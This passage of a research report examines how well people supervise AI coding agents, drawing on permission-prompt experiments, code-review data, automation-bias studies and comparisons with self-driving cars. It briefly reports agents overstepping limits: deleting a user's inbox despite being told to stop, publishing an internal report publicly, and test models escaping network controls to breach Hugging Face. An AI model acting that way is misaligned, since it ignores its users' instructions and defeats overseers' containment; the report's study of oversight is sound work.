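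That is more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped the dangerous command. But more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment should have been blocked, and the baggage-screening experiments showed that people find common targets more easily than rare ones. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone. Real users of coding agents see far more prompts and far fewer bad ones.

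### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

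Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Their interruptions did not become rarer, which is reasonable evidence that users who approve actions automatically haven't simply stopped paying attention.

Interruptions are weaker evidence that people would catch a dangerous action. Anthropic had Claude classify why people interrupted, and in 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or correcting something. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds.

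Experienced users may also set the agent longer jobs, which gives them more to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, the agent took about 5 actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of the tool differed by as much, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupted 9% of turns would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions. This is only a rough illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

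People also have to interrupt an agent in time. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Watching an agent works better when a long task is gradually going wrong than when a single command does damage within a second.

### Twice the output, with less human review

Code review normally happens before a change joins the shared code, and the reviewer can take as long as the change needs, but the volume of changes makes review difficult. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed.

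The company roughly reached its target. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1 times but reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

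The percentages understate how much code nobody read, because the volume of pull requests grew. The table combines the percentages with that growth, starting from 100 pull requests and assuming that both cover the same periods.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

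People at the company therefore did more reviewing in total, but about nine times as many changes were accepted or rejected without any human review.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that the company merged, meaning accepted into the shared code, stayed roughly flat. So did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Flat reverts are welcome news, but a defect leads to a revert only after several other things have happened. Let f be the share of submitted changes with a serious defect and m the share of those that review misses. Let n be the share of the missed defects that somebody then notices, and v the share of those that the developers fix by undoing the change instead of repairing it. Then

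revert rate = f × m × n × v

A flat revert rate shows only that three shares, multiplied together, haven't changed much: the share of code changes with defects, the share of those defects that review misses, and the share of missed defects that people later notice and revert. Better AI models might have halved the first share while less careful review doubled the second, in which case no more defects got through than before. Or the second might have risen by half while the third fell by a third, because fewer people knew the code well enough to spot a fault. The revert rate would still be flat, but 50% more defects would have got into the software. Automated reviewers could also have caught defects that people no longer looked for.

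He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change went in, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same collection of code than a new feature. However, they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while pull requests in general grew 1.8 times. Developers may have been fixing old faults, or the new code may have contained more of them, and the data don't show which. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they warn that counting reverts misses defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The study would probably have detected a sudden collapse in quality but might have missed a slow accumulation of faults.

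### Do reviewers go easier on AI-written code?

Reviewers at this company apparently gave AI-written changes no less scrutiny than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The volume of pull requests seems to have made review less thorough for all of them, AI-authored or not.

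Evidence from other projects is mixed:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster than human ones. But those from four of the five drew more comments on average, which doesn't fit the idea that nobody read them. Agents may get simpler tasks.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.
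- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from developers who did not own the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

Comments and review rates measure attention, but a reviewer can comment at length on variable names and still miss a security hole. To measure m for code review, researchers would have to plant known defects in AI-written and human-written code, give both to the same reviewers, and count the defects they miss and the code they wrongly flag.

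Controlled research from 2025 and 2026 mostly covers related questions, not how well people check AI-written code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. This suggests that AI help can draw reviewers' attention to trivial issues, but the experiment concerned AI-written reviews, not AI-written code. In an eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. A controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues found that code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to maintain, which is evidence about the code's quality, not about how well people check it.

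In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled and field studies of how AI pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and how readily they trust the AI. There are therefore still few measurements of what share of defects people miss in AI-written code, or of whether that share is higher than in a colleague's code.

### Every step, or a few that matter

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues against asking a person to approve every agent action. It compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same agent, one that refers 5 actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The person who gets 500 soon approves them without looking, so the second safeguard can let more harm through even though it involves more oversight.

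Whether asking less often stops more harmful actions depends on how well the software chooses what to ask about. The share of harmful actions a person stops is the share they are shown multiplied by the share of those they catch. In Anthropic's study, people who were asked about every action caught 13.6% of the harmful ones. Suppose that asking rarely would keep the catch rate at the 17% seen early in sessions. Asking rarely would then do better only if the selected prompts included at least 80% of the harmful actions. In very long sessions, where the catch rate when asking about everything falls to about 5%, including 30% would be enough. Even with perfect selection, the person would stop no more than 17% of harmful actions unless the prompts also became easier to judge or people had more reason to read them.

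Having people approve a plan might improve c because they would be judging something they understand. In Anthropic's June study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who can't interpret a shell command may still see that a plan to restructure the customer database is a bad idea. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, some agents, such as Devin, already ask users to approve the plan instead of each step.

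Harmful actions often arise from obstacles that no plan mentions. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report internally would have had no warning. Checking at intermediate points could help. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred it to confirming only at the end, but the method people prefer may not be the one that catches the most errors.

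Yan's experiment is also evidence against the assumption that fewer prompts are safer. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they then approved much of what came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

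Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show which feature made the difference. Some participants may also have been happy with an action they hadn't requested. Still, moving a decision earlier apparently helps only if the person makes it then.

Irreversible actions are the most obvious ones for a person to check. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions in its sample of business and developer traffic appeared irreversible, though this estimate relies on Claude's own classification. A system that required approval for only those actions would prompt a person once every 125 actions on average, which would leave time to explain each one properly. The scheme would fail whenever the software misclassified an irreversible action as harmless. Backups and version history, which some of Salerno's interviewees rely on, reduce the number of actions that can't be undone.

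Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own study gives little reason to rely on a one-line prompt in the middle of a session for this review. A separate review of the exact commands and their effects, before the agent is allowed to act on the live system, would at least give the reviewer time and a reason to read them.

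## Does the danger carry over from vehicles to software agents?

A driver at 70 mph has a second or two to react, while a user who is unsure about a command can leave the permission prompt open and answer it later. If intermediate autonomy were dangerous only because people have too little time, software agents would mostly avoid the problem. *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, a 2024 Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, assumes that they don't, and presents partial automation in cars as a warning to coders and doctors who use AI "co-pilots".

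| Feature | Partially automated car | Software agent | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Seconds | Unlimited while a prompt is open, almost none once a command runs | Mostly weakens it |
| Ability to pause | Stopping in a live lane is risky | Stopping usually costs only a delay | Weakens it |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | Backups can undo many actions, but not a leak or a sent message | Weakens it for most actions |
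| Visibility of failure | Usually obvious within seconds | Sometimes hidden for months | Strengthens it |
| Work per supervisor | One car | Hundreds of actions, sometimes from several agents | Strengthens it |
| Asking for help | A Level 2 car may give no warning | The agent can explain the problem and wait | Weakens it, if the agent recognises the problem |

### Time, pausing and undoing

When a software agent asks for permission, it waits for the user's answer before acting, so nobody has to take over partway through an action. The central worry about Level 3 cars, whether someone who was reading can drive competently ten seconds later, therefore has almost no equivalent for software agents. The exception is when a user lets the agent act without asking, because a command can then do damage before anyone has read it.

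Pausing is usually safe too. An exception is an agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database, which may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. Developers can often prevent this by writing such operations so that they either complete or have no effect.

Software agents' mistakes vary more in how reversible they are than driving mistakes do. Anthropic graded the harm in real Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Driving has similar extremes, from a wobble within the lane to a fatal crash. But few serious driving failures can be completely repaired the next day, as a deleted database can if there is a good backup.

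### Hidden failures and more work

A software fault can be repaired only if somebody notices it. A driver who fails to see a stopped car finds out almost at once, but a fault in a program may have no effect until a customer uses a rare feature. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* quotes the writer Dan Davies on managers who will have to check AI-written text. Davies points out that people know immediately when their legs stop working, but not when their judgement does. He expects companies to overestimate how much their staff can check, because they may not discover the mistake for a long time.

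One person may also supervise far more work. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its staff review the finished pull requests in the morning. A single action can also have wide effects. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and an automated check flagged the command. In a permission prompt, a command like that may be no longer than one that lists the files in a folder.

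An agent can also describe a problem and wait for an answer. But like a Waymo asking its remote staff for help, it can ask only about problems it recognises. If it has misunderstood the task without realising, the user has to notice the mistake unprompted.

Moving from vehicles to software agents mostly removes the danger that a person will take over too late, but the person's attention can still lapse, and some failures are harder to notice. Experiments are needed to test whether people still become complacent when nothing is rushing them.

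### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were correct.

He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise on the first 12 applications with feedback. The table covers the other 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figures for recruiters with AI are his estimated effects added to the averages for recruiters without AI.

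| Accuracy of the AI | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent about a third less time on each application than those with the worse one. They had enough time, since 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes and Dell'Acqua had hired them for an hour. He also paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

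Recruiters with the 85% AI spent almost as long as those with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the worse AI made recruiters slow down than that the good AI made them lazy, as people often retell it. The number of sections they opened in each application, his other measure of effort, did not clearly differ.

The experiment also doesn't establish that better AI led to worse decisions. The gap of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). When Dell'Acqua also scored how confident recruiters were in each decision, those with the worse AI did better, but the result was only marginally significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes,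 while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some".

In terms of the earlier formula, the AI's failure rate f fell from 25% to 15%, but the recruiters wasted the improvement. The final error rate H stayed at about 25%, with no clear rise.

Collins points out that the recruiters who used the 85% AI would have done better by simply following it. They were wrong 25.6% of the time, compared with 15% for the AI. They must therefore have overruled correct advice in at least one decision in ten, and in more if they caught any of its mistakes. This is the term *a*, the harm that supervision itself creates, and here it was large. The experiment is the clearest support so far for the strongest version of the claim, that removing the person and keeping the same machine would help.

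The experiment supports that reading for a task at which the AI was better than the people. Dell'Acqua explains that employers want a person involved partly because applicants can tailor a CV to fool the software, but his experiment had no such applicants. The HBS AI Institute, where he worked, has since presented the result as relevant to AI agents. But the recruiters made the decisions themselves, with the AI's advice, and a coding agent's user often knows things the agent doesn't, such as which database the company must not lose.

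### A model with a hump

Dell'Acqua also built a mathematical model in which decisions are worst at intermediate reliability. A correct decision is worth 1 to the person making it, and the effort of checking a candidate subtracts C, which is less than one half. Checking always reveals whether the candidate is good. The person first sees the machine's signal and calculates the probability that the candidate is good. If that probability is between C and 1 − C, the person checks. Otherwise the person trusts the machine.

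Errors rise and then fall as the machine improves. The person makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because they check everybody, and none with a perfect machine, even though they check nobody. In between, errors occur because the machine is sometimes confidently wrong and the person doesn't check.

But the model also limits the height of the hump. The person skips a check only when the chance of a mistake is below C, so the overall error rate can't exceed C. If the burden of checking is 1% of what a correct decision is worth to the checker, fewer than one decision in a hundred will go wrong. The hump can be high only if checking is burdensome or the checker bears little of the harm, as when an employee approves commands that could damage a customer's data.

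The model also assumes that people are excellent checkers when they try. Dell'Acqua says accuracy would still dip if their checking were only good. The recruiters in his study, working alone, were right 72% of the time.

### Wrong advice about mammograms

Radiologists have more expertise in their task than the recruiters had in predicting maths scores, and their mistakes matter more because they can miss a cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next step in a patient's care. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

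| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images the AI had labelled wrongly. They also read faster as the session went on.

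These percentages probably exaggerate the harm. Every reading came with a suggestion, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to clinics, because Dratsch's team simulated the AI.

A study published in July 2026 adds the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers worked in Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

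They had looked around only about 6% less, their eyes settling on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. They seem to have looked at the problem and relied on the machine anyway, like the drivers on Victor's test track who hit an object in plain view.

Other results are more encouraging:

- In the same study, readers handled the AI's false alarms better than the same images unaided. They correctly cleared 39% of those cases, up from 21%.
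- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.
- Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice only about a third of the time, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.
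- Twelve radiologists who read examinations from 150 women detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it, and took about as long, according to RSNA.

People using an AI tool can overlook more of the cases it misses and still do better overall. If the tool misses 10% of cancers and readers detect 32 percentage points fewer of those, they need to detect only 3.6 points more of the other 90% to find as many cancers as they would without it. In the eye-tracking study, the AI had missed 35% of the cancers because the researchers wanted enough misses to study.

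The readers performed worst when the AI flagged nothing. That is a bad sign for agents that ask users only about actions the software flags as risky, because users will tend to treat everything else as safe.

People reading mammograms and reviewing job applications relied on advice they could have checked, even though neither task needs an immediate response. Complacency therefore doesn't require time pressure. Time pressure mainly determines whether someone who notices a failure can still do anything about it.

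### What a 13.6% catch rate is worth

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so the miss rate m was 0.864. With nobody checking, m would have been 1, so removing the user would multiply the same agent's harm by 1 / 0.864, or about 1.16. An unsupervised agent that failed 13.6% less often would do no more harm than the supervised one.

The same experiment allows a comparison with the automated check, which let through only six of the commands that testers stopped.

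| Who checks each command | Miss rate | Harm compared with the user alone |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 86.4% | 1.00 |
| Nobody | 100% | 1.16 |
| The automated check | 11.0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 10.4% | 0.12 |

Adding a user to the automated check would cut the remaining harm by only about 5%, even if the user tried as hard as they would without the check.

These figures also make a hump unlikely from here on. A miss rate of 86.4% can rise by at most a factor of 1.16, so any improvement that cuts the agent's failures by more than 13.6% reduces total harm, even if users stop reading prompts. A hump can occur only if supervision was once effective. If users had caught 90% of an earlier agent's dangerous commands, the miss rate would have risen more than eightfold since then, and the agent's failures would have had to fall by the same factor to keep total harm from rising.

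Nobody seems to have measured such a period. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, in which people who had to approve every action missed about 40% of the assistant's overreach, but seven of the 18 actions were overreach. If a real coding agent did something dangerous once in 50 actions, the share of dangerous actions that people miss (m) would be roughly double that in the experiment, but the frequency of dangerous actions (f) would be about 19 times lower, so total harm would be lower. This is at most a rough indication, because the tasks and the people differ so much.

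The break-even figure assumes, among other things, that failures are equally severe with and without the user checking, and that the agent takes the same number of actions either way. If failures did twice as much damage on average once nobody was checking, the agent would have to fail 57% less often. Anthropic says that team and enterprise customers who use its automated mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If the number of actions grew by as much, the agent would have to fail 31% less often per action.

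The calculation also ignores other checks, such as code review and backups. These don't change the ratio if they catch the same share of failures whether or not the user sees the commands, but a user who never saw the commands may be slower to spot the damage. If developers protecting their own systems caught half of all dangerous commands, removing their review would double the harm.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automated mode. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions. Both modes also included some kind of check, so the comparison provides little evidence about running an agent with no check at all.

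### Does risk simply rise with autonomy?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk increases as people give up more control. On this view, danger does not peak at intermediate autonomy, and "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" ranks agents on five levels. At the lowest, an AI model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the next three, the model picks which branch the program follows, then which tools it uses, then which steps it takes and when it stops. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper considers values such as accuracy, privacy and security, and concludes that many risks grow at each level. For example, errors accumulate over several steps, and an agent with access to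 a bank account can empty it.

By their scale, a coding agent is near the top even if its user approves every command, because the scale mainly ranks what the software can do. Intermediate autonomy, as this report uses the term, depends on who deals with failures. An expanded formula separates the two:

harm = N × f × m × S

N is the number of actions, and S is the average damage from an uncaught failure. Mitchell and colleagues mostly give reasons why N, f and S would rise as agents gain more freedom, while the argument from cars is about m. Both arguments can be right, and Mitchell and colleagues accept part of the argument from cars when they write that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually correct.

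The paper reviews literature and products but doesn't measure harm, so it can't show how fast risk rises or whether human control offsets it. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Staff found the error by comparing different warning systems. This strongly supports human control where people have independent evidence and a reason to look at it, but a user who sees one line of code in a prompt usually has neither.

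An incident in July 2026 supports their caution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI models in the company's cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models, and Mitchell and her co-authors worked there when they wrote their paper. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary coding agents do harm. But it shows that unattended operation is not yet the safe end of the scale, because the technical limits meant to contain the agents failed.

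People at OpenAI also missed or did not act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had far more time to respond than the seconds a driver gets.

Weak supervision may be more effective against a failure that takes many steps. If a user has a 13.6% chance of stopping each dangerous command, the chance of stopping at least one of ten is 77%. This assumes that every step looks dangerous and that the user's chance of stopping each one is independent of the others. If instead one user in seven reads every command and the rest read none, ten steps give no more protection than one.

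### A Level 4 for software

A software agent could do without a human backup, as a Level 4 car does within its limits, if its tasks were bounded, its actions were reversible, and it could recover without relying on an alert person.

The limits on a task should be enforced from outside the agent, not just stated in its instructions, so that they hold even when the agent is wrong about them. An agent that only has a copy of the data can't delete the original, and one without a password for the payment system can't spend money. These limits reduce S, the damage from each failure, however inattentive the user is. Mitchell and colleagues also call for clear boundaries on what agents may do, so people who disagree about autonomy could still agree on setting such boundaries.

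For reversible actions, a saved state can serve as the agent's safe place to stop. *The Handoff Problem* compares Waymo's stopping places to the diversion airports along an airliner's route. An agent could similarly save a version before each risky step. Restoring that version wouldn't undo a published secret or a sent payment, so those actions would have to stay outside the agent's limits or wait in a queue long enough for someone to cancel them.

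Recovery is the hardest condition to meet. A backup that a company keeps for 30 days cannot undo a fault that takes 60 days to appear. To recover without an alert person, software must detect the failure as well as reverse it. That is realistic when a program can test the result, such as whether a web page shows the right price, but much less so for a subtle security hole or a misleading report.

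Claude Code's automated mode meets part of this standard. It tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude then usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the mode returns to manual approval. If the user is away, the agent waits, which is a good minimum risk manoeuvre. But if the user is present and clicks through prompts by habit, the most suspicious sessions get a much weaker check than the automated one. In that respect the mode resembles Level 3. Stopping the task and requiring the user to start a separate review would be closer to Level 4.

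Developers could test a claim to Level 4 by planting failures, leaving the agent alone, and counting how many cause lasting harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 10,000 causes such harm, they would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without any. Unlike a carmaker, they can run those tasks on copies of real systems, where a failure should harm nobody. But this is only safe if the copies are isolated, and the isolation failed in OpenAI's tests.
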